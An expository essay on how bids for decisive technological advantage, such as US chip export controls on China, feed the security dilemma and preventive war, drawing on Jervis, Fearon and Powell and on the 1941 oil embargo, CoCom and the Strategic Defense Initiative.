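# How bids for decisive technological advantage destabilise great-power rivalry: AI, chips and the security dilemma

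## What a bid for decisive advantage is, and why it can backfire

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. China has responded by building up its own chip industry and restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers elsewhere need. Both governments regard AI as a source of military and economic power, and each worries about what the other would do with a large lead. Great powers have tried before to pull so far ahead that a rival could no longer compete, and rivals have seen the attempt coming and acted in response.

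A power can open such a gap in two ways. In a denial strategy, it tries to gain or keep a lead by cutting a rival off from a technology or its inputs. In an acquisition strategy, it tries to gain a lead by building or seizing a technology faster than the rival can. Denial does harm at once, because a state under embargo loses goods it was buying. That state knows who cut off the supply and can work out how long its stocks will last. A crash programme does no immediate harm but could leave its owner much stronger, and the rival has to guess how far along the programme is and what its owner means to do with the result. A government can pursue both strategies at once, and the effects add up because each widens the gap that the rival expects to face.

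The extreme outcome of either strategy is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into discussions of AI with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means enough superiority for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, because the holder may also have to be safe from attack, now and later. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not rule the world with them. But a rival can be frightened simply because it expects to be much weaker in a few years than it is now, and most of the theory below concerns that more modest fear.

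### The security dilemma

Herz (1950) named the underlying problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each must worry that others will attack or subjugate it. Each therefore gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. In Herz's account, this can happen even if no group is malicious, and the competition has no natural stopping point because no group ever feels entirely safe.

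Most scholars now use the version of the security dilemma that the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, so that the other responds and both may end up worse off. A householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but a state usually can't protect itself without alarming other states. Britain before the First World War lived on imports and needed a navy strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.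 Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British overlooked what the Germans knew well, that the Royal Navy could threaten German colonies and trade in every quarrel.

That oversight is common, and Jervis emphasises it. Leaders tend to assume that the other side knows their intentions are peaceful, so if it arms anyway, they conclude that it must be planning aggression. His example is a 1949 exchange in the US Senate over the treaty that founded NATO, the Western military alliance. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a nation contemplating attack had anything to fear from the treaty, much as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved that the Soviet Union was contemplating an attack. Leaders who think this way also believe that the only cost of more arms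 is the money, so they buy too many.

Two models of conflict give governments opposite advice. In the spiral model, threats and build-ups provoke a rival that is mainly afraid, so restraint and reassurance work better. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 reappraisal of Jervis's work, describes the security dilemma, in which states that want only security can still end up competing, as the rational foundation of this model. In the deterrence model, weakness encourages a rival that wants to expand, so firmness works better. If a government misjudges which kind of rival it faces, its concessions will encourage an ambitious state or its threats will frighten a fearful one into arming.

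Jervis accepts that sensitivity to the security dilemma can do harm. British leaders in the 1930s, who blamed the First World War partly on needless hostility, were predisposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy of conciliation would have suited a Germany of that kind, but it helped to destroy Europe. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that uncertainty about Hitler explains Britain's early concessions, but that war came as the uncertainty lifted. Shortly before the fighting began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, Halifax saw no way of accommodating him. Better information can therefore lead to war when a state learns that it faces an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy.

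The security dilemma is more severe when a state has more to lose by wrongly trusting a rival. A state that could withstand a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does, but a more vulnerable state will react to the first ambiguous sign. Jervis illustrates this with the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how much harm losing the race would do. Opponents of the programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

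A bid for decisive advantage makes bargains between rivals harder to keep, because it aims to open a gap too wide for the loser to recover from. Rivals can ordinarily keep a bargain through reciprocity, with each cooperating as long as the other does and punishing any breach. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that this breaks down for two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but could each shoot the other in the back. Whoever is shot cannot retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings does not make a promise of peace safe. The rivals' position becomes more like this as a technological lead gets closer to being decisive.

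### Attack, defence and the four situations

According to Jervis, two variables determine when one state's gain in security must be another's loss. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than holding one's own. Both geography and technology affect this balance. Oceans, mountains and buffer zones slow an attacker down. Trenches and machine guns favoured the defender in 1914, while heavy mobile artillery favoured the attacker in other periods. The second variable is whether observers can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. A fortress is recognisably defensive because it cannot be used to invade a neighbour. Russia's wide railway gauge was also defensive, since it hampered any army crossing the border by train, including Russia's own.

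Many people have doubted that offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said at the disarmament talks between the world wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive according to which end of it you are looking at. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles, which sound purely defensive. Jervis grants that no clean definition exists, but holds that many cases are clear enough to be useful and that the answer depends on the balance between a weapon's offensive and defensive uses in a given setting. Nuclear weapons even reverse the common-sense view of which systems are threatening. If peace rests on each side's ability to destroy the other's cities in reply to an attack, a state that shields its own cities threatens its rival, because it could strike without fear of retaliation.

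Put together, the two variables give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. A contented state buys the same arms as an aggressor, and striking is the best way to protect what it has. | The dilemma remains but is milder. A build-up adds more to its owner's security than it takes from the rival's. |
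| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Contented states can show what they are by what they buy, and offensive purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without menacing anyone, and an aggressor gives itself away. |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the upper right cell, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies that can defend can usually also advance. His nearest match for the upper left is Europe before 1914, though he also places it, in a sense, in the lower right. Given the real power of trenches and machine guns, Germany and France could each have made their frontiers close to impregnable without threatening the other. But their leaders, who had watched Prussia win quick wars in the 1860s and in 1870–71, believed attack had the advantage and acted accordingly. Governments respond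 to the balance they perceive, which they can misjudge for decades.

States can sometimes move from one cell to another by agreement. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the Pacific. Japan's fleet was then too small to beat America's far from Japan, and an American fleet without secure bases would have struggled to reach Japan. For about a decade, each gave up some ability to attack in exchange for the other doing the same. Such agreements have been rare, which Jervis attributes either to states' unwillingness to guarantee one another's security or to the difficulty of agreeing on which weapons are offensive and which are defensive.

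### Why a declining state may attack

The security dilemma explains why states arm and distrust one another, but Fearon argues that it does not by itself explain why they fight. Because war is destructive, both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of the spoils it would produce. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states may still fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later.

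The commitment problem leads to preventive attack: an attack made now because the balance of power is expected to get worse. (A pre-emptive attack answers a blow thought to be imminent. Writers on AI do not always keep the two apart. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the months or years before one state builds a superintelligent system, and describes the danger as pre-emptive war; in the usage here it is mostly preventive.)

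A simple example illustrates the mechanism. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year for ever. Both discount the future by a factor d, so 1 next year is worth d today and the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d). War imposes a one-time loss of c on each side, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The declining state wins with probability p1 if it fights this year and p2 if it fights next year or later.

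If the declining state attacks now, it can expect p1/(1 − d) − c. If it keeps the peace, the most it can hope for this year is the entire prize, 1, because a rising state anxious to avoid war might hand over all of it. From next year the rising state, now stronger, will concede only enough to keep its rival from fighting. That is worth p2/(1 − d) − c to the declining state, or zero if war would leave it with less than nothing. So it attacks now if

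p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p2/(1 − d) − c).

If d = 0.9, the whole prize is worth 10. With c = 0.5 and even odds today (p1 = 0.5), attacking now is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 to the declining state. If its chances of winning will fall to 0.3, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, so it attacks. If they will fall only to 0.45, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so it stays at peace. The tipping point is about 0.44, so with costs this low, an expected loss of about six percentage points is enough to make it attack.

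The attack wastes resources, and both states know it. They could agree to split the prize evenly for ever, which would be worth 5 to each of them, compared with the 4.5 that each expects from an immediate war. The agreement fails because next year the rising state will have a 70 per cent chance of winning. It could then expect 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 5. Even if it sincerely intends to keep its word, the declining state can see that it will have no reason to do so next year, and nobody can enforce the bargain.

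A high enough cost of war removes the motive to attack. At c = 5, half the value of the entire prize, attacking now yields 5 − 5 = 0 while waiting yields at least this year's 1, so even a fall to 0.3 gives no motive to attack. The motive is already gone at c = 4. (Fearon's own condition is a shorter inequality without the floor at zero. At c = 5 it would give the declining state a negative share of the prize in later years, so the version here includes the floor.) Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", and in this example attacking is indeed worse than waiting when the cost of war is high enough.

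The declining state in this story attacks because, as Fearon stresses, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. Both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, unlike states in the spiral model, which misread them. This limits how far reassurance can help manage a technology race. Convincing a rival of one's good intentions can clear up a misunderstanding, but it does much less when the rival believes every word and still expects worse terms in five years.

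Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace, meaning what is left of the prize after each side gets what it could have won by fighting. In the example, the prize is worth 10 and each side could get 4.5 by war, so the surplus is 1. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.3, the rising state could get 6.5 from war next year, which is worth 5.85 today. That is 1.35 more than it could get by fighting now, which exceeds the surplus, so no division of next year's gains could prevent war. If the chance falls only to 0.4, the gain is 0.45 and a deal is possible, but only if the rising state leaves its rival part of the surplus. The calculation above assumes that it takes the whole surplus, so war still follows at 0.4. The stronger side's willingness to share can therefore prevent war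 when power shifts at a moderate rate, but not when it shifts quickly.

Powell argues that the same logic lies behind conflicts that do not look like preventive war. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. When war would destroy a fifth of what two patient states are fighting over, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war, whether it comes from economic growth or from the difference between striking first and striking second. States can also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights. A concession then weakens the state that makes it in the next round of bargaining, and if one concession would shift power enough, the weaker side may prefer to fight at the outset.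 Goods that can strengthen both an economy and an army raise a similar difficulty for anyone who proposes to trade them for restraint.

This simple model leaves out a good deal. Its states know exactly how fast power is shifting, whereas governments watching a new technology do not. They can only fight or acquiesce, whereas real states can also sabotage, sanction, find allies or speed up their own programmes. The model also assumes that one war settles everything for good and that the rising state cannot slow its own rise. Fearon observes that a rising state may escape attack by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it away, and eighteenth- and nineteenth-century powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours take compensating gains. Finally, the model treats rising states as peaceful because they have every incentive to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic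 Theory of War*, point out that this is hard to reconcile with Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which they count among weak but rising states that went to war anyway.

Fearon is cautious about how much of history the mechanism explains. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military power, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. That hope is hard to reconcile with a settled decision for preventive war. He concludes that the preventive motive made German leaders far more willing to risk war, but that the war also needed other causes.

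### Arms races and crises

Arms races and crises are dangerous in different ways, and a policy can reduce one danger while increasing the other. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build up faster, and crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a confrontation. Jervis links each to a different question about the balance of attack and defence.

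For arms races, he asks how much a state must spend to cancel a dollar of the other side's offensive spending. If fifty cents is enough, a rival answers an extra $100 with $50, the first side answers that with $25, and the total levels off at about $200. If it takes $1.20, the responses grow to $120, then $144, then $173, and keep growing until one side runs out of money or decides to stop. For crises, he asks whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces each side already has. The classic danger is vulnerable weapons. A bomber on an open airfield is useful only if its owner strikes first, while a missile submarine at sea can survive an attack, so its owner has no reason to hurry.

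The Anglo-German naval race before 1914 shows that an arms race can be intense without creating pressure to strike first. It was expensive and badly damaged relations between the two countries. But mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made attacking a fleet in harbour hopeless, so when war came each navy prepared to defend itself. The pressure to strike first came from the armies, whose commanders believed that whoever mobilised first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation.

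Even there, Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first produces war on its own. Europe's leaders had lived at peace for years with the same weapons they held in July 1914. In Fearon's model, a first-strike advantage rules out every stable bargain only when the gap between a state's chances of winning as attacker and as defender exceeds both sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. If a state would win six times in ten by attacking and four times in ten by defending, the combined costs would have to be less than a fifth of the prize. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage shrinks the range of acceptable deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

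An arms race can also lead to war more slowly. Powell notes that a state must keep deterring an enemy year after year, and may come to prefer a war that might end the threat to the endless expense of deterrence. A bid for decisive advantage may set off a costly race that never becomes a war, or give the rival a reason to act before the lead is complete. If the bid creates a valuable and fragile target, it may also make the next confrontation over an unrelated matter harder to control.

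### The chips, and how a government withholds them

The contest between the United States and China depends on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute comes mainly from AI accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. A large data centre holds many thousands of them. The American firm Nvidia designs the most widely used accelerators, and its best-known Chinese competitor is Huawei. Chip designers use specialised software, most of it also from American firms.

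An accelerator is of little use if data reach it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

Nvidia does not manufacture its own processors. It sends its designs to fabrication plants, or fabs, which print circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced fabs belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which has most of its leading-edge capacity in Taiwan. A fab's critical tool is the lithography machine, which uses light to project a circuit's pattern onto the wafer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, the shortest wavelength in commercial production, and these machines contain German optics and American light-source technology. ASML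 and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. A fab can make fairly advanced chips with these older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows output and produces more defective chips. American and Japanese firms supply most of the other precision equipment fabs need.

China's strongest position lies further upstream, in refining. Silicon is plentiful, but few countries refine gallium, germanium or rare earths. China produces almost all of the world's refined gallium, dominates rare-earth refining and is the leading producer of germanium. Most of these materials do not go into AI processors in any quantity. Gallium is important in radar and power electronics, germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses, and rare earths in the strong magnets inside electric motors, including the very precise motors in chipmaking machines.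 The ores exist in many places, but other countries gave up refining them because the work was dirty and paid badly. Rebuilding that capacity takes years, though it is a much more familiar engineering task than copying an extreme-ultraviolet machine, which took ASML and its suppliers about two decades to bring to market.

No country alone can make a leading AI chip from raw materials to finished product or deny one to a determined rival. The United States has great influence over chip design and equipment, but it needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate.

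The legal tool both sides use is the export control, a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or services abroad, or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. It publishes a list of controlled items, often with numerical thresholds such as a chip's processing speed. An exporter has to check the item against this list and also check the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If a rule applies, the exporter requests a licence, which BIS can grant, grant with conditions or refuse. For some goods and destinations, officials must start from a presumption of refusal. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which sellers may not ship controlled goods without permission, whatever the stated purpose.

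American rules also apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods made abroad if their makers used American software or equipment. Almost every advanced fab does, so an American regulation can stop a factory in Taiwan from filling a Chinese order. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) also runs a licensing system, which covers minerals among other things.

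Buyers evade export controls through front companies in third countries, and designers build products that fall just under a threshold. A rule that covers the shipment of a chip may not cover a customer who rents its use over the internet. Even when a control works, the government behind it can tighten or relax it at short notice. This flexibility is useful in negotiations, but it also creates a commitment problem for the buyer. A licence granted this year does not guarantee supply next year, so a country that depends on one has reason to start looking for a substitute while the goods are still arriving.

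## Earlier cases: the 1941 oil embargo, CoCom and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Governments have depended on unfriendly suppliers before. In 1941 Japan went to war with the United States, its main oil supplier. The Soviet Union spent four decades smuggling and stealing technology that Western countries would not sell it, and in the 1980s its leaders had to decide how to respond to an American attempt to build a defence against their missiles.

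### Japan and American oil, 1940–41

By 1940 Japan had held Korea for thirty years and Manchuria for nearly ten, and its army was three years into a war to conquer the rest of China. Much of the steel, machinery and fuel for that war came from the United States, which opposed the conquest. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, traces how Washington used this dependence. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940. That July President Franklin Roosevelt banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel, some lubricants and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. He extended the ban to all scrap iron in September, the month in which Japan allied itself with Germany and Italy. Steel and iron ore followed in December, and copper, nickel and zinc in January 1941. After that, officials added to the list almost every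 week. The United States also wanted the metal for its own rearmament, which gave most of these measures a second justification. Japanese steelmakers, who relied on American scrap, had to draw down their stocks and run mills well below capacity.

Crude oil stayed off the list. Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil and bought at least three-quarters of those imports from the United States, which in 1940 produced 63 per cent of the world's petroleum. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced only 3 per cent but were the one other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs. In October 1940 Roosevelt told his secretary of state that cutting off oil would force Japan to attack the Indies.

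In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of Malaya, Singapore and the Indies. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japanese buyers then needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release the dollars. Roosevelt meant to let some oil through and vary the amount, and he spoke of a noose that he could jerk now and then. But officials who wanted harsher sanctions, including Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, controlled the paperwork and refused every application. Roosevelt discovered in August that oil exports had stopped completely, and he let the stoppage stand. Britain and the Netherlands had also frozen Japanese assets, and together the three governments cut off between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

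Japan had enough oil stored for 18 to 24 months of normal use, but it would run out considerably sooner in a major campaign. On 6 September 1941 Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the national planning board, told a conference held before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even under strict limits on civilian use. Two months later the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said the armed forces' ships would stop moving in two years. Japanese planners also expected their navy to fall from 70 per cent of America's warship tonnage in late 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, because Congress had approved an enormous building programme in 1940.

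The Americans would restore trade if Japan left its alliance with Germany and withdrew from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that Washington would next demand withdrawal from Manchuria and Korea. The commitment problem here lay with the United States, the supplier, because nothing could stop it from using the same threat again once Japan had given way. Japanese leaders also found the terms humiliating, and Record gives pride as much weight as oil.

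Between April and December the ministers and service chiefs who set war policy met 56 times. They decided to seize the oilfields of the Indies along with Malaya and the Philippines, and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering. Few of them expected to win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had said in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. Japan's leaders hoped that bloody fighting from island to island would wear down American voters until Washington accepted a settlement that left Japan its core gains on the mainland. Acheson had been sure that no rational Japanese could expect an attack to bring anything but disaster. Many Japanese leaders shared his view of the odds, but they thought surrender and slow economic ruin were worse than war.

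Scholars disagree about how much the embargo contributed to the war. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland sets out a general theory in which such a cut-off is a leading cause of war. Liberals tend to think that trade discourages war, because fighting would sacrifice the profits. Realists, who emphasise power and insecurity, tend to think that dependence on a rival makes a state vulnerable and more willing to fight. Copeland argues that either side can be right, depending on whether a government expects trade to continue. If it does, peace is worth keeping, but if it expects a cut-off, war may look better than decline. In his example, trade raises an economy from 100 units to 110. Because the economy has specialised, it would fall to 85 if the trade stopped, so it depends on its partner for 25 units even though it gained only 10 by trading.

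*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of Copeland's book and his reply. One reviewer, Patrick Shea, objected that an economy cut off from trade can readjust and return to its earlier level, say 100. Copeland answered that its rivals would have grown to 115 or 130 by then, and that great powers worry about their relative position. Japan might in time have recovered from losing American oil, but two oil-rich rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, would have overtaken it in regional military power. Shea also asked why Japan waited until the oil had stopped, if expectations are what matter. Copeland replied that governments try to restore trade before they fight. Japan went through three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 and moved definitively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent.

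Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, was unconvinced by the book's larger claims. Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 per cent of his cases. But a sample of crises and wars leaves out powers that stayed at peace, perhaps because they traded. Fordham also questioned Copeland's view that domestic politics rarely matters. In Japan, assassinations and other pressures had helped produce a leadership that would rather fight a war it would probably lose than give up great-power status. Different leaders might have accepted the American terms.

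The main alternative explanation is that Japan's own expansion caused both the embargo and the war. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause, though he also blames Washington for misjudging how Japan would respond. The order of events supports him, since American restrictions followed the war in China and the alliance with Germany, and Japan's leaders approved the move into southern Indochina on 2 July, more than three weeks before the asset freeze. Copeland accepts much of this. He thinks Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June. He also thinks Roosevelt kept the embargo to prevent that attack, knowing Japan would turn south instead. If so, Japan would still have gone to war after a trade deal, but against a different enemy. The embargo explains the timing and target of the attack much better than it explains why Japan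 was willing to fight another great power.

The two explanations overlap, because dependence on America was one of Japan's reasons for wanting an empire. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, describes self-reliance as Japan's main foreign policy priority before the war. Yet the fighting in China used more American oil, and as Japan advanced further, America imposed more restrictions. Copeland calls this kind of sequence a trade-security spiral.

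Historians also dispute whether Washington stopped the oil on purpose. In Record's familiar account, officials went further than the president intended. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate, and that American policy had been cultivating Japan's dependence on American oil since soon after the First World War. Record can only guess why Roosevelt let the stoppage stand. Roosevelt may have thought that a reversal would look like retreat, or that war was coming anyway and Japan should enter it short of fuel. Whatever Washington intended, Tokyo had to respond to the loss of American oil.

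### CoCom and the Soviet bloc, 1949–94

Denial worked much more slowly against the Soviet Union. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. It never had a treaty, because some governments did not want to publicise their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met in Paris and agreed on lists of technologies that members would not sell to the bloc. Most of these, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery, had both civilian and military uses. A member could ask for an exception by arguing that an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to be put to military use. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) uses this history to assess current American controls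 on China.

The lists of controlled exports tended to grow. American officials began with finished products and later tried to control the know-how for making them, which is harder to classify as civilian or military. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners for tighter limits on personal computers, although ordinary shops sold them. Members of Congress publicised cases in which Western goods had helped the Soviet army, so officials found it safer to restrict too much than too little.

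Moscow risked falling further behind the West. Soviet leaders recognised early in the Cold War that the West was better at inventing and using advanced technology, and the gap mattered more as weapons came to depend on electronics. But the Soviet Union had plenty of oil and traded mostly with its own allies. An embargo on Western computers could limit the accuracy of its missiles, but it would not stop its factories or ground its air force.

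The Soviet Union responded by stealing Western technology. In 1963 the KGB, its main intelligence service, set up a section called Directorate T to acquire Western equipment, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were working on this worldwide. Some sixty operated from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The agents bribed customs officials, planted people in Western firms and set up dummy companies. The deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that intelligence operations, some open and some secret, accounted for about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The US Defense Department later calculated from a Soviet defector's documents that the effort had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

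Western companies also knowingly sold banned goods. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had propellers far more advanced than earlier Soviet ones, which made the boats much quieter and harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg had supplied computer-controlled milling machines that ended up at a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of the rules. France's excuse was that its machines only slightly exceeded the permitted limits. During the thaw of the 1970s, CoCom members had also granted one another thousands of exceptions a year. The United States let a company sell precision grinders for ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

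The embargo had so many holes that Moscow had little reason to consider anything as drastic as war. It could get much of what it wanted through bribery, and some of the rest by waiting for a Western government to relax the rules. The worst quarrels over technology sales were inside the Western alliance. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European firms supplying a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, said a friend had deeply wounded Britain. European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts.

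Scholars still argue over whether CoCom achieved much. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, thought the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. In 1978 the head of the Pentagon's export-control effort said controls on electronics had helped give America a lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on problems within the Soviet economy. A factory manager had to meet a production quota, and installing unfamiliar equipment could make him miss it. Soviet managers in the chemical industry made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Engineers spent years copying a Western plant, and the technology had advanced by the time they finished. Because the Soviet Union made such poor use of the technology it did obtain,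 it is hard to know how much of the remaining gap the embargo caused.

Lind and Mastanduno apply the same argument to China and are pessimistic. They expect the American control list to keep growing and the controls to weaken as a result, because a longer list is harder to police and costs allied firms more business. Chinese companies compete in world markets and are good at absorbing foreign technology; China makes 80 per cent of the world's exported solar cells. Allied cooperation was difficult even when trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate against them. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom because a formal body would force these countries to choose between Washington and Beijing.

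The study goes further and suggests that export controls may speed up Chinese innovation. The evidence for this is weaker. A breakthrough made under an embargo does not show how far the same engineers would have got with unrestricted supplies, and the study reports that Chinese firms spend more money and use more energy when they work with older chips. Its argument that restricted technology will get past the controls is much better supported, as is its warning that a rival can be dangerous without catching up. The Soviet Union trailed in most technologies for decades and still threatened NATO throughout that time.

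### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983

The United States also tried to gain an advantage by developing new technology. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a system to destroy Soviet ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. The Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, formally began the next year as a programme of research into advanced defences, including beam weapons in space. It took nothing from the Soviet Union, which would be worse off only if the research produced a working missile defence.

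Even an imperfect missile shield can look like preparation for an attack, because it is much more useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose an American shield could stop 300 warheads. If the Soviet Union launched several thousand in a surprise attack, the shield would make almost no difference. But if the United States struck first and destroyed most Soviet missiles on the ground, Moscow might have only 350 warheads left to fire back, and only 50 would get through.

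Soviet leaders read the plan this way from the start. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs their response from internal Soviet documents. He notes that American intelligence analysts had reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences, judging that Moscow would have little confidence in them against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened retaliatory one. The United States was also improving its ability to destroy Soviet weapons on the ground and was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory at very short notice. These programmes added to Soviet suspicion and looked to Moscow like parts of one plan.

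The first large Soviet response imitated the American programme. In July 1985 the leadership approved two packages of research, one mainly on ground-based missile defence and the other on space weapons. Soviet defence firms had lobbied hard for them to win money for their own projects, most of which were years old. The space package included nearly every launcher and satellite project under way in the country, among them the Mir space station. The leadership asked only for a technical base by 1995, in case the country needed a layered defence, and did not commit to deploying anything.

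Soviet enthusiasm faded quickly, as the history of the laser weapon Skif shows. The Soviet Union had begun the project in 1976, but engineers still lacked a suitable laser, so under the 1985 plan they hurried to launch a mock-up. By February 1987 the government was worried about its position in arms talks and cancelled every experiment on board that might look like a weapons test. The spacecraft flew in May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error, which probably spared Moscow embarrassment. All work on its successor had stopped by September.

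Meanwhile, a commission of Soviet scientists under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had given the government reason to worry less, concluding that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Planners turned to cheaper ways of getting missiles through a shield, and in July 1987 they presented a coordinated programme. A missile is easiest to see and hit while its engines are burning, so they looked at engines that would burn for less time. They also considered rotating the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, and adding decoys and manoeuvrable warheads. One study proposed giving a large missile eight second stages to present the defender with many targets early in the flight. Other projects were meant to attack the shield's satellites.

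Nearly all of this used existing technology and cost far less than the missile defence it was meant to defeat, so by Jervis's reasoning the competition would tend to level off. The Soviet Union never installed the missile countermeasures. Officials kept them as plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They could also build any changes into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s.

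The shield did more immediate damage to negotiations. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons if the United States confined its research on space defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders wanted limits on the American programme partly because they struggled to restrain their own defence industry while it continued. Two days after the summit, they ordered the military to speed up work on countermeasures. The resulting plans gave them enough confidence to stop insisting on limits to the shield, and in December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

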